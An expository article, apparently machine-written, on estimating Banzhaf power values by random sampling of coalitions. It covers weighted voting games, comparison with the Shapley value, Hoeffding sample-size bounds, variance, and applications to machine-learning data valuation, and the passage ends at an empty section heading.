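# Monte Carlo Estimation of Banzhaf Values in Cooperative Games

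## Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Banzhaf value

In cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together, the Banzhaf value measures how much one player matters to the group. It is the average change in a team's result when the player joins, taken over every possible team of the other players. Lawyers and political scientists have used it since the 1960s to measure the power of voters whose votes carry unequal weight. Machine-learning researchers now use it to measure how much a feature contributes to a model's prediction, or how much a training example contributes to the model's accuracy.

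The number of teams doubles with each added player, so for large groups people usually estimate the average from a random sample of teams. This is called the Monte Carlo method.

### Games and coalitions

A cooperative game has a set of m players and a characteristic function v that assigns every coalition a number, called its worth. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set, so there are 2^m coalitions. Four players form 16 coalitions, and twenty form more than a million. Computing v(S) for one coalition S is called an evaluation, and computational effort is usually measured in evaluations. In a vote, an evaluation means adding up a few weights. In machine learning, it can mean training a model from scratch on a subset of the data, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes.

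Most theorists, including Feys (2026) in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, set the worth of the empty coalition to 0. The Banzhaf value does not require this convention because it depends only on differences in worth.

In a simple game, every coalition either wins, with worth 1, or loses, with worth 0. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, adds the condition of monotonicity, which means that extra members can never turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Voting rules normally satisfy this condition, but games from machine learning need not. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) studies a game whose players are training examples. A coalition has worth 1 if a classifier that uses the coalition's nearest examples labels a given test point correctly. Adding an example with the wrong label can make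 a correct classification incorrect, but can never make an incorrect one correct.

A weighted voting game is a simple game in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins when its weights add up to at least a quota. For example, [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] denotes a game with quota 6 and four players with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Some voting rules that are not stated in terms of weights can still be written this way. The United Nations Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel reproduces this rule exactly with a weight of 7 for each permanent member, a weight of 1 for each of the others and a quota of 39. In the Council of the European Union, a qualified majority needs 55% of the member states, and those states must hold 65% of the population. No single list of weights can express both conditions. Sampling works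 on either kind of game because it only requires evaluating v.

### Marginal contributions and swings

The marginal contribution of a player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. In a monotone simple game it is 1 if S loses without i and wins with i, and 0 otherwise. A coalition S for which it is 1 is called a swing for i. Many authors instead call i pivotal, critical or decisive.

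The other m − 1 players can form 2^(m−1) coalitions. The Banzhaf value of player i is the average marginal contribution over all of them:

β_i = (1 / 2^(m−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], where S runs over every coalition of the other players.

For a monotone simple game this is the number of swings divided by 2^(m−1).

The game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] is small enough to work through by hand. Let the players be A, B, C and D, in descending order of weight. A can join eight coalitions of the other three players. Since A has weight 4, its swings are the five coalitions with a total weight from 2 to 5. The empty coalition and D alone stay below 6 even with A, and B, C and D together already have 6 without A. The same count for each player gives the following.

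| Player | Weight | Swings | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | {B}, {C}, {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} | 5/8 |
| B | 3 | {A}, {A, D}, {C, D} | 3/8 |
| C | 2 | {A}, {A, D}, {B, D} | 3/8 |
| D | 1 | {B, C} | 1/8 |

B has 1.5 times as many votes as C but the same power, because swapping one for the other never changes the result. A coalition that contains just one of them gets its other votes from A and D, who together contribute 0, 1, 4 or 5. Whether the coalition contains B or C, it reaches the quota if A and D contribute 4 or 5 votes and falls short if they contribute 0 or 1.

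A player can even have voting weight but no power. Between 1958 and 1973, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, with a quota of 12. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, recall that Luxembourg could never affect a decision. All the other weights were even, so the other members could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the outcome. Game theorists call such a player a null player or dummy, and its Banzhaf value is 0.

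### A fair coin for every other player

The formula gives each of the 2^(m−1) coalitions the same weight. This weight is the probability that the coalition forms if each of the other m − 1 players joins or stays out according to an independent toss of a fair coin. The Banzhaf value of i is therefore i's expected marginal contribution to a coalition formed this way. In a monotone simple game, it is the probability that this random coalition is a swing for i. In the example, three coins decide whether B, C and D join, and A's vote changes the result with probability 5/8.

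The Banzhaf value has the same interpretation in larger games. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* lists the values for the United States Electoral College as a game with 51 players, each casting its electoral votes as a bloc. With 1990s weights, the state with 54 electoral votes has a value of 0.466, so it would decide almost half of elections if the other players voted by coin toss. A state with 3 votes has a value of 0.023.

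The Banzhaf value β_i is the probability that player i is critical in a uniformly random coalition, so it can be estimated by sampling. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) draw one random bit for each other player to form a coalition, check whether player i is critical in it, and repeat. The share of draws in which i is critical estimates β_i without summing over every coalition.

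β_i also equals the average worth of the coalitions that contain i minus the average worth of those that do not. In the example, six of the eight coalitions with A win and one of the eight without A wins, so the difference is again 6/8 − 1/8 = 5/8. Evaluating a single coalition therefore gives some information about every player, including those outside it.

Real voters do not decide by tossing coins, and critics have objected to the measure for this reason. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, observe that power indices look like pure definitions but depend on a statistical model of voting, usually the coin-toss model. John Banzhaf, the American lawyer after whom the value is named, had already accepted that the model differs from actual elections. In his view the measure describes the power that the rules themselves give each voter, before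 anyone knows the parties, issues or candidates. The dispute is about what the value means for politics. For estimation, the coin toss is part of the definition, and a computer can simulate it easily.

### The normalized index

The four values in the example add up to 12/8, and in general Banzhaf values have no fixed sum. Dividing each value by the total gives shares of power, called the normalized Banzhaf index, which here are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. Bachrach and colleagues use "Banzhaf index" for the unnormalized average, while Kovács and colleagues reserve it for the shares. The word "absolute" is used to specify the unnormalized version.

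The choice matters because normalizing discards information. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) compares two committees in which a proposal needs three votes. The fourth member has no vote in [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] and one vote in [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. When the fourth member gains a vote, the first member's absolute value rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because there are more ways to find two allies, but the first member's normalized index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Anyone who read the index as a quantity of power would wrongly conclude that the first member had lost influence.

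*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) considers games with a few large voters and many very small ones. In the limit, the small voters' Banzhaf values add up either to nearly zero or to a sum that grows without bound, and a slight shift in a large voter's weight can switch the game from one case to the other. The normalized index divides by the total of all voters' values, which includes this sum, so a large voter can raise its normalized index by giving up votes. Weber took this as an argument against using the Banzhaf value to measure voting power at all. However, his example is mainly a problem for the normalized form, because the absolute Banzhaf value has no such divisor.

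A player's absolute Banzhaf value can also be estimated from that player's marginal contributions alone, but estimating the normalized index requires the values of all the players, and an error in any of them affects the result.

### The contrast with the Shapley value

The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. For simple games it is usually called the Shapley–Shubik index. It also averages marginal contributions, but over orderings of the players. In each ordering, the m players join one at a time, and player i's marginal contribution is the change in the coalition's value when i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of these contributions over all orderings.

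In a random ordering of the m players, the number of players ahead of player i is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1. The Shapley value therefore gives every coalition size the same total weight and divides it evenly among the coalitions of that size. The Banzhaf value favours medium-sized coalitions because a fair coin toss decides whether each other player is in the coalition. With 21 players, the coalition that i joins has between 6 and 14 members about 96% of the time under the Banzhaf value and about 43% of the time under the Shapley value. The empty coalition has a weight of 1/21 in the Shapley value and less than one in a million in the Banzhaf value.

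Weber describes the Banzhaf and Shapley values with a single construction. Each player other than i independently draws a position uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and i joins the players whose positions come before its own. If i's position is fixed at 1/2, each other player comes before i with probability 1/2, as in a fair coin toss, and i's expected marginal contribution is its Banzhaf value. If i's position is also drawn uniformly at random, its expected marginal contribution is its Shapley value.

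In the four-player example the Shapley values are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, the same as the normalized Banzhaf index. They match because every swing in the table has one or two members, and with four players the Shapley value happens to give each coalition of those two sizes the same weight, 1/12. The two measures differ in Napel's game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], where the largest player has 45% under the Shapley value and 44% under the normalized Banzhaf index, and each of the smallest has 11.7% and 12% respectively. The two measures always rank the players of a weighted voting game in the same order, but in other simple games their rankings can differ.

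More fundamentally, Shapley values always add up to the worth of the full set of players, a property called efficiency, while Banzhaf values need not. Efficiency suits the division of a fixed prize, but it can hide differences in influence. In a committee of five, each member's Shapley value is 1/5 under both unanimity and simple majority. The Banzhaf value is 1/16 under unanimity, where a member decides the matter only if all four others agree, and 6/16 under simple majority. Felsenthal and Machover use this kind of case to separate power as a voter's expected share of a prize, which the Shapley value measures, from power as influence on the outcome, which the Banzhaf value measures.

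### Origins and present uses

Several people invented the idea independently. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published it in 1946, defining a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Under coin-toss voting that amount is half the Banzhaf value. For A in the example it is 13/16 − 1/2 = 5/16. Penrose doubled the definition in 1952, but hardly anyone in the field read him. Banzhaf arrived at the same measure in 1965 by counting the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) expressed power as a fraction of all combinations and applied it to the Electoral College. By then New York's highest court had adopted some of his arguments and required counties to support weighted voting plans with a mathematical analysis.

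The sociologist James Coleman developed the Banzhaf measure independently in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a RAND Corporation paper that reached the wider literature in 1971. His version counts every subset of voters once and ignores the order in which they vote. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, then derived the measure from axioms and showed that researchers in fields as different as sociology and electrical engineering had been working with equivalent theories. They also recommended the absolute value over the normalized one, but most users ignored this advice.

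Researchers still apply these indices to voting. Kovács and colleagues computed both indices for an enlarged European Union. If six Western Balkan countries joined, the smallest present members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every present member would lose power, and Ukraine would become the fifth most powerful state.

In machine learning, the players are usually features or training examples. For feature attribution, evaluating v(S) means running the model with only the input features in S available. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced the Banzhaf value to data valuation, where v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the examples in S. A simpler method, removing one example and measuring the drop in performance, uses only a single marginal contribution, so an example with a duplicate in the data appears worthless.

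Averaging over all coalitions reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) analyzes a model in which examples fall into clusters, and a cluster adds a fixed worth u once a coalition contains any of its members. In a cluster of c examples, each contributes only if none of the other c − 1 is present, so its Banzhaf value is u / 2^(c−1). For a cluster of eleven, that is u/1024, while the Shapley value is u/11, because the first example in an ordering contributes all of u and each is equally likely to be first.

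Users may want redundant points to have small values. Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled noise points to a small two-dimensional data set, away from the test points. The noise points all had Banzhaf values of zero and the original points' Banzhaf values did not change, but the original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. This example covers only one data set and one type of classifier, but it shows why some users prefer the Banzhaf value for ranking data when they do not need the values to add up to a total.

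### Variance and standard error

Estimates from random coalitions differ from the true value by chance, and a few statistical terms describe how much. The mean, or expected value, of a random quantity is its long-run average. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is in the original units. A's marginal contribution to a random coalition is 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 5/8, its variance is 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64, and its standard deviation is about 0.48.

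The average of k independent draws has the same mean as a single draw, so it is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Its variance is k times smaller, so its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √k times smaller. With 100 random coalitions, the standard error for A is about 0.048, so about 95% of estimates would fall within 0.1 of the true value, 0.625. Halving the standard error takes four times as many coalitions.

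The additive error of an estimate is its distance from the true value, and the relative error is that distance divided by the true value. An additive error of 0.05 is a relative error of 8% for A and 40% for D.

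## Estimating one player's value from random coalitions

The definition of the Banzhaf value doubles as a recipe for estimating it. To estimate β_i from k random coalitions:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the other m − 1 players. The players whose coins show heads form a coalition S.
2. Evaluate v(S) and v(S with i), and write down the difference.
3. Repeat with fresh tosses until there are k differences.
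4. Average them. The average, β̂_i, is the estimate.

For player A in the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], four rounds of coin tosses might produce the coalitions {B}, {D}, {B, C, D} and {B, D}. A turns {B} and {B, D} from losing to winning. {D} still loses with A, and {B, C, D} wins without A. The differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0.5, while the true value is 0.625.

Each draw takes two evaluations, so T = 2k for one player. In a monotone simple game, if S already wins, the difference must be 0 and there is no need to evaluate S with i. When half of the sampled coalitions S win, this removes a quarter of the evaluations. Bachrach and colleagues instead start from a random coalition that contains i and check whether it wins but loses without i. Both versions include each other player by a fair coin flip, so they are equivalent.

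### Why the average is unbiased

Let X_j be the difference from draw j. It is player i's marginal contribution to a coalition formed by fair coin tosses, so its expected value is β_i. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the average of X_1, …, X_k has expected value (1/k) × kβ_i = β_i.

The argument holds for any game, even with k = 1. The average also stays unbiased no matter how the draws depend on each other, as long as each coalition, taken on its own, comes from fair coin tosses.

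In a monotone simple game, each of the k differences is 0 or 1, and their sum is the number of swings among the sampled coalitions. This number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability β_i. The share of swings is therefore also the maximum likelihood estimate of β_i, the value that makes the observed count most probable.

### How many draws are enough

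An unbiased estimate can still be far off. A single draw in a simple game is unbiased, yet it always gives 0 or 1. The standard error measures the typical distance, but it depends on the true value, which the user does not know. Bachrach and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For k independent draws that all lie between 0 and 1, it bounds the probability that their average lands at least ε away from its expected value:

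Pr(|β̂_i − β_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

The proof uses the sum D of the k deviations X_j − β_i. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when D ≥ kε. For any s > 0, this is equivalent to e^(sD) ≥ e^(skε). A nonnegative quantity reaches a positive threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold. Since the draws are independent, the mean of e^(sD) is a product of k equal factors, and Hoeffding proved that each is at most e^(s²/8). The probability of overestimating by at least ε is therefore at most e^(k(s²/8 − sε)). Setting s = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving e^(−2kε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²).

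To keep the probability of a miss at or below a chosen level δ, set 2e^(−2kε²) ≤ δ and solve for k:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many draws, the interval from β̂_i − ε to β̂_i + ε contains β_i with probability at least 1 − δ. If the number of draws k is fixed instead, the same guarantee holds with ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k)).

With ε = δ = 0.025, the estimate should lie within 0.025 of the true value with probability at least 97.5%. Since ln(2/0.025)/(2 · 0.025²) ≈ 4.382/0.00125 ≈ 3,505.6, the user needs 3,506 draws, or at most 7,012 evaluations. Reducing ε increases the number of draws much faster than reducing δ. Halving ε to 0.0125 quadruples the number of draws to 14,023, while cutting δ from 0.025 to one in a million raises the number only to 11,607.

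The number of players does not appear in the formula. Estimating one player's value takes the same 3,506 draws in a game of 20 players as in a game of 2,000, although the larger game has about 10^596 times as many coalitions. Accuracy depends on the number of draws, not on the share of coalitions they cover. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million.

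The number of players still matters because each draw needs m − 1 coin tosses and an evaluation often takes longer in a larger game. Also, ε is an additive error. The smallest states in the Electoral College have a value of 0.023, so an interval of ±0.025 is too wide to distinguish them from a player with no power.

A normal approximation to the binomial distribution would give slightly shorter intervals. Bachrach and colleagues decided against it because it holds the confidence level only approximately, and the small errors add up when a user builds many intervals. They call the Hoeffding version conservative, since its guarantee is exact for every simple game and every k. They also prove limits on how much any other method could improve on it.

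### Games with other payoffs

Many games have marginal contributions other than 0 and 1. Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, give Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws that lie anywhere in an interval [a, b]. If R = b − a is the width of that interval, the number of draws becomes

k ≥ R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of draws depends on R and ε only through their ratio, so changing units does not affect it. If a player always adds between 0 and 10 points, estimating the player's value to within half a point takes 877 draws at δ = 0.025, the same number as estimating a value to within 0.05 in a monotone simple game.

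R depends on what the user knows about the game in advance. Suppose v is the accuracy of a classifier, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding a training example could change the accuracy by anything from −1 to +1, so R = 2 and the required number of draws rises from 3,506 to 14,023. If adding a player never lowers v, R is 1. Knowing the sign of one player's contributions also gives R = 1 for that player. In the nearest-neighbour game of Zhang and colleagues, a mislabelled example contributes either 0 or −1, so R is 1 even though the game is not monotone.

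The interval must contain the marginal contribution to every coalition, including those the sample misses. The spread of the sampled differences therefore cannot replace R, because a rare coalition may produce a much larger difference. A cautious R can require many more draws than necessary. For example, if the user can only be sure of R = 2 but the actual differences span no more than 0.1, the formula prescribes 400 times as many draws as it would with R = 0.1. Bachrach and colleagues similarly note that the algorithm for the Shapley value hardly changes outside simple games, but that the range can greatly affect its running time.

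### All players, and their ranking

The simplest way to estimate every player's value is separate sampling, which runs the algorithm once for each player. Each of the m intervals may then miss its player's true value with probability up to δ. With 51 players and δ = 0.025, the guarantee allows more than one miss on average.

The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each interval misses with probability at most δ/m, the chance of any miss is at most δ. Putting δ/m in place of δ gives

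k ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

draws for each player and mk draws in all, which is on the order of (m/ε²) ln(m/δ). For the 51 players of the Electoral College with ε = δ = 0.025, each player needs 6,652 draws instead of 3,506, and the total is 339,252. The logarithm makes the stricter confidence level cheap. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from starting afresh for every player.

The union bound does not require the m estimates to be independent, so they can share samples. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui (2021), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games*, use this for the Shapley–Shubik index. When voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, exactly one of them turns it from losing to winning, so each ordering provides a sample for every player. All m estimates together then need ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) orderings, or 6,652 for the whole Electoral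 College.

Their second algorithm removes the dependence on m. If a player is pivotal in some ordering, swapping that player with the next heavier one makes the heavier one pivotal. The algorithm therefore divides the credit for each ordering equally among the L heaviest players, where L depends on the ordering. The player in i-th place by weight receives at most 1/i per draw, so R = 1/i and that player's interval needs only 1/i² as many draws. The probability that an interval misses the true value shrinks so quickly down the list that the sum of these probabilities hardly grows as players are added. At ε = δ = 0.025, 3,603 orderings are enough for any number of voters.

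The intervals can also be used to rank the players. If no two intervals overlap and each contains its true value, sorting the players by their estimates gives the correct order. By the union bound, the probability that any interval misses its true value is at most δ, so the probability of getting non-overlapping intervals in the wrong order is also at most δ. The sample sizes should be fixed in advance, because the bound does not account for the repeated chances of error that come from adding draws until the intervals separate.

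Ranking players with close values takes many draws. Matsui and Matsui list exact values of 0.2596 and 0.2512 for the states with 33 and 32 electoral votes. When all estimates are within ε of the true values, two players' intervals are certain to separate once ε is less than a quarter of the gap between their values. For these states, that means ε ≈ 0.0021 and about 950,000 draws per state. The intervals of players with equal values, such as B and C in the four-player example, always overlap unless at least one misses the true value.

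Ranking players by their confidence intervals is usually unnecessary in a weighted voting game, because a heavier player never has a smaller value than a lighter one, so the weights already give the order. It is more useful in simple games without weights, such as a network game in which each player controls a link and a coalition wins if it can carry a required flow from one point to another.

### How the guarantee performs in tests

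Bachrach and colleagues tested their algorithm on random weighted voting games. They drew the weights either uniformly from 1 to 20 or from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, 2 or 3, and set the quota at random between a quarter and three quarters of the total weight. The games had 10 to 13 players, few enough to compute the exact values for comparison, though computing the Shapley–Shubik index from its definition for 13 players took about an hour on an ordinary PC of the time.

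The algorithm was run 10,000 times on each game to measure the average error and the share of estimates that missed by more than ε. The table gives sample results for the Banzhaf value. The formula gives the number of draws, and the number of coalitions is 2^(m−1).

| Weights | Players | ε | δ | Draws per player | Coalitions per player | Average error | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
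| Uniform | 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 3,506 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Uniform | 11 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,952 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Uniform | 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.00009 |
| Uniform | 13 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 877 | 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| Normal, s.d. 1 | 13 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,952 | 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Normal, s.d. 3 | 12 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 3,506 | 2,048 | 0.004 | 0.00003 |
| Normal, s.d. 1 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 877 | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
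| Normal, s.d. 3 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 512 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |

Errors larger than ε were between 25 and about 800 times rarer than the δ that the experimenters had set. The average errors were roughly a quarter to a sixth of ε, but this comparison makes the method look better than it should. Only a few estimates should be off by more than ε, so the average error would be well below ε even if exactly a share δ of them were.

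In four of the eight games the formula prescribes more draws than there are coalitions, so listing every coalition would have taken less computation and given the exact value. The experiment tests the guarantee, but the games are too small to show any practical advantage of sampling. The conclusions about accuracy still apply to larger games, because the binomial distribution depends only on k and β_i, not on the number of players.

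Because the guarantee was so conservative, Bachrach and colleagues repeated the test with fewer draws. In six 12-player games, they looked for a fraction of the prescribed number that would still keep the share of misses below δ. A quarter was enough in four games, and the other two needed 31% and 44%. The Shapley–Shubik index needed slightly less, about 19% in five of its six games.

Taking a quarter of the draws is not safe in general. Most players in these games have values much smaller than 1/2, the worst case that Hoeffding's inequality allows for, but the largest state in the Electoral College has a value of 0.466. With a quarter of the 3,506 draws, its estimate would be off by more than 0.025 about 14% of the time, instead of the 2.5% the user wanted.

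Acharya and colleagues tested their method on 18 European Union countries under the Treaty of Nice, where a winning coalition needed 74% of the voting weights, 62% of the population and more than half of the countries. With ε = δ = 0.01, all their estimates of the normalized index were within 0.0005 of the exact values. They present this as confirmation of the guarantee, but they averaged 20 runs before comparing them with the exact values. Averaging makes the typical error more than four times smaller, and the average doesn't show whether any single run missed the error bound.

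### Sampling power indices since 1960

Researchers were estimating power indices by sampling before Banzhaf published his. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley's RAND memorandum of September 1960, *Values of Large Games, IV*, applied Monte Carlo methods to the Electoral College. It used the Shapley–Shubik index, so they sampled orderings of the states rather than coalitions chosen by coin tosses. They gave no complete confidence interval, and Hoeffding did not publish his inequality until 1963.

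Mann and Shapley compared several ways to get more out of each random draw. According to Matsui and Matsui, the effective one was a "cycling scheme". It sets one state aside, shuffles the others, rotates the shuffled order through all its cyclic shifts, and inserts the chosen state at every position in each shift. With 51 players, one shuffle yields 50 × 51 = 2,550 orderings. Each is equally likely to be any ordering of the players, so the average is unbiased. But the orderings depend heavily on one another, so the whole batch counts as a single draw in Hoeffding's inequality.

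In *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, Illés and Kerényi (2019) credit the idea of sampling the Shapley value to a 2009 paper, published almost half a century after the RAND memorandum. They first illustrate their own method on a 51-player voting game. They shuffle the players and then twice move the last third of the line to the front, which gives three orderings. Using all three lowered the standard error for the largest player by 6% in one test and 10% in another, compared with the same number of independent orderings.

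*Values of Large Games, VI* (Mann and Shapley, 1962) showed how to compute the index exactly for all 51 players in the Electoral College, which provided a check on the earlier sampling estimates. The exact results supported the sampling study's conclusion that the system favours the larger states. For his 1968 article, Banzhaf used Mann and Shapley's exact program and a separate IBM program for his own measure, and reported that the two sets of results differed by a few percent at most.

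Matsui and Matsui's survey, published in 2000, describes a Monte Carlo estimator for the Banzhaf value. It draws the same number of coalitions for each player, counts the swings, and then corrects the estimates so that no player has a lower value than a player with less weight. If the sample gives 0.250 for a state with 33 votes and 0.258 for a state with 32, both states receive the average, 0.254. Matsui and Matsui prove that averaging neighbouring players' estimates yields the maximum likelihood estimate among all sets of values that respect the order of the weights. They do not bound the estimate's error, but Bachrach and colleagues later did.

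Without such a bound, it is hard to know when to stop. *Banzhaf Power Index*, a web page from the University of North Carolina's computer science department, describes a program that sampled coalitions in the Electoral College using 1990s weights. The program drew 4.29 billion coalitions, checked which states were critical in each, and ran for almost 25 hours. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, that many draws put all 51 values within 0.0001 of the truth with 95% probability, even though they cover only about two millionths of the 2^51 coalitions. The page's author nevertheless suspected that the sample was too small, on the theory that a simulation must cover some minimum percentage of all possible outcomes.

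Matsui and Matsui's exact values for the same weights confirm this. In Banzhaf's model, a citizen's power is proportional to the state's value divided by the square root of its population. A Californian is 3.345 times as powerful as a Montanan under the exact values, and the program's estimate was 3.344.

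## The variance of marginal contributions and the problem of rare swings

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a player's marginal contributions, so it gives the same number of draws for a player who swings half of all coalitions as for one who swings one in a million. The actual error depends on the variance of the contributions.

Let X be player i's marginal contribution to a random coalition. As with any average of k independent draws, the variance of β̂_i is Var(X)/k, so the

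standard error of β̂_i = √(Var(X) / k).

In a monotone simple game, X is 0 or 1, so X² = X and the mean of X² is β. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

Var(X) = β − β² = β(1 − β).

The variance is largest at β = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and it shrinks towards zero as β approaches 0 or 1. If two players have the same β, estimating it is equally hard for both, whatever the quota and the number of voters.

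If a player's marginal contribution X lies between 0 and R, then X² is at most RX, so the variance is at most β(R − β). For fixed β, the standard error therefore grows no faster than the square root of R. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, prove a similar result for the Shapley value when the range is much larger than the value itself, but with unspecified constants. The bound does not hold when contributions can take both signs. For example, a player who adds 1 to half of the coalitions and subtracts 1 from the other half has a Banzhaf value of 0 and a variance of 1.

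### Why Hoeffding's count is too high

For large k, the average of k draws approximately follows a normal distribution. The estimate then misses β by more than ε with probability δ when

k = z² Var(X) / ε²,

where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ. For δ = 0.025, z is about 2.24. A player with β = 0.1 has a variance of 0.09, so with ε = 0.025 the formula gives about 720 draws. Hoeffding's formula gives 3,506.

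Most of this gap comes from the variance, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at β = 1/2, where the variance is 2.8 times as large as at β = 0.1. The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from requiring a guarantee, since even at β = 1/2 the normal approximation gives only 2,010 draws. Jiang and Hickernell (2014), in *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables*, put this factor at 3.64 to 5.09, but their formula for the normal count contains z where it should contain z². With the correction, the factor is between 1.3 and 2.2 for δ between 0.01% and 10%. Their experiment also shows that Hoeffding's count is conservative for small probabilities. They estimated 500 probabilities between 0.001 and 0.1 at 95% confidence, and every estimate was within its tolerance.

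The variance also explains why Bachrach and colleagues could use a quarter of Hoeffding's count in most of their 12-player games. At ε = δ = 0.025, a quarter is enough for any player with β below about 0.12. One game with nearly equal weights needed 44%. With 12 equally weighted voters and a quota near half the total, each voter has a value of 462/2,048, or about 0.23, and the normal approximation gives 40% of Hoeffding's count. The reported fractions are all multiples of one sixteenth, and the smallest above 40% is 7/16, or 44%.

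Maleki and colleagues criticize an earlier method for estimating the Shapley value because it relies on the normal approximation, whose error is unknown when the distribution of the contributions is unknown. This objection is weaker for simple games, where the number of swings is exactly binomial and the error is easy to compute. With β = 0.1 and 724 draws, the true probability of a miss is about 2.6%, against a target of 2.5%.

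### Additive and relative error

Dividing the standard error by β gives the relative standard error r, and solving for k gives the number of draws it requires:

r = √((1 − β) / (βk)), so k = (1 − β) / (β r²).

Players with small Banzhaf values need fewer draws to reach a given additive error but more to reach a given relative error. In the Electoral College, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 2,490 draws for the largest state (β = 0.466) and 225 for the smallest (β = 0.023). A relative standard error of 10% requires 115 draws for the largest state and about 4,250 for the smallest.

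By the formula, the expected number of swings in the sample, kβ, must be about 1/r² when β is small. The sample therefore needs about 100 swings for a relative standard error of 10% and about 10,000 for 1%, however many draws that takes.

Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to guaranteeing a relative error. To guarantee an error of at most rβ, the user has to set ε = rβ, and the number of samples then grows as 1/β² instead of 1/β. Jiang and Hickernell met this problem when they tried to extend their method to relative error, and called the required number of samples extravagant for small probabilities.

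### A majority of 101 and a unanimous 30

In a simple majority vote with 101 voters, a voter is decisive when exactly 50 of the other 100 vote yes. The probability p of this is C(100, 50)/2^100, or about 0.080. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 1% takes (1 − p)/(0.01²p), or about 116,000, draws. Getting within 1% of p with 95% probability takes 444,000 draws by the normal approximation and 2.9 million by Hoeffding's inequality.

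The number of draws needed for a given relative standard error grows slowly with the number of voters m, because β falls only as the inverse square root of m. With 10,001 voters, β is about 0.008 and a relative standard error of 1% takes 1.24 million draws. That many draws is manageable if each evaluation only adds up votes, but would be prohibitive if each one meant training a model.

The problem is much worse in unanimity games. Ryzák and Kroupa (2026), in *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, show that if a coalition wins exactly when it contains every member of a group T, each member of T has a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−|T|), where |T| is the size of the group. For 30 players who must all agree, that is 2^−29, or about 1.9 in a billion. With a million random coalitions, the estimate for a given player is 0 about 99.8% of the time. If one swing does turn up,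 the estimate is one in a million, which is 537 times too high.

The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the many zeros on average. Its additive error is also usually tiny, since an estimate of 0 is off by less than 2 × 10^−9. But it is useless in relative terms, because a relative standard error of 10% would take about 54 billion draws, a hundred times the number of coalitions that the other 29 players can form.

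Swings are also rare when training data is redundant. In the clustered model described earlier, each of eleven interchangeable examples contributes to only one coalition in 1,024. Estimating one example's value with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 102,000 draws, which require roughly twice as many training runs.

### What a sample without swings proves

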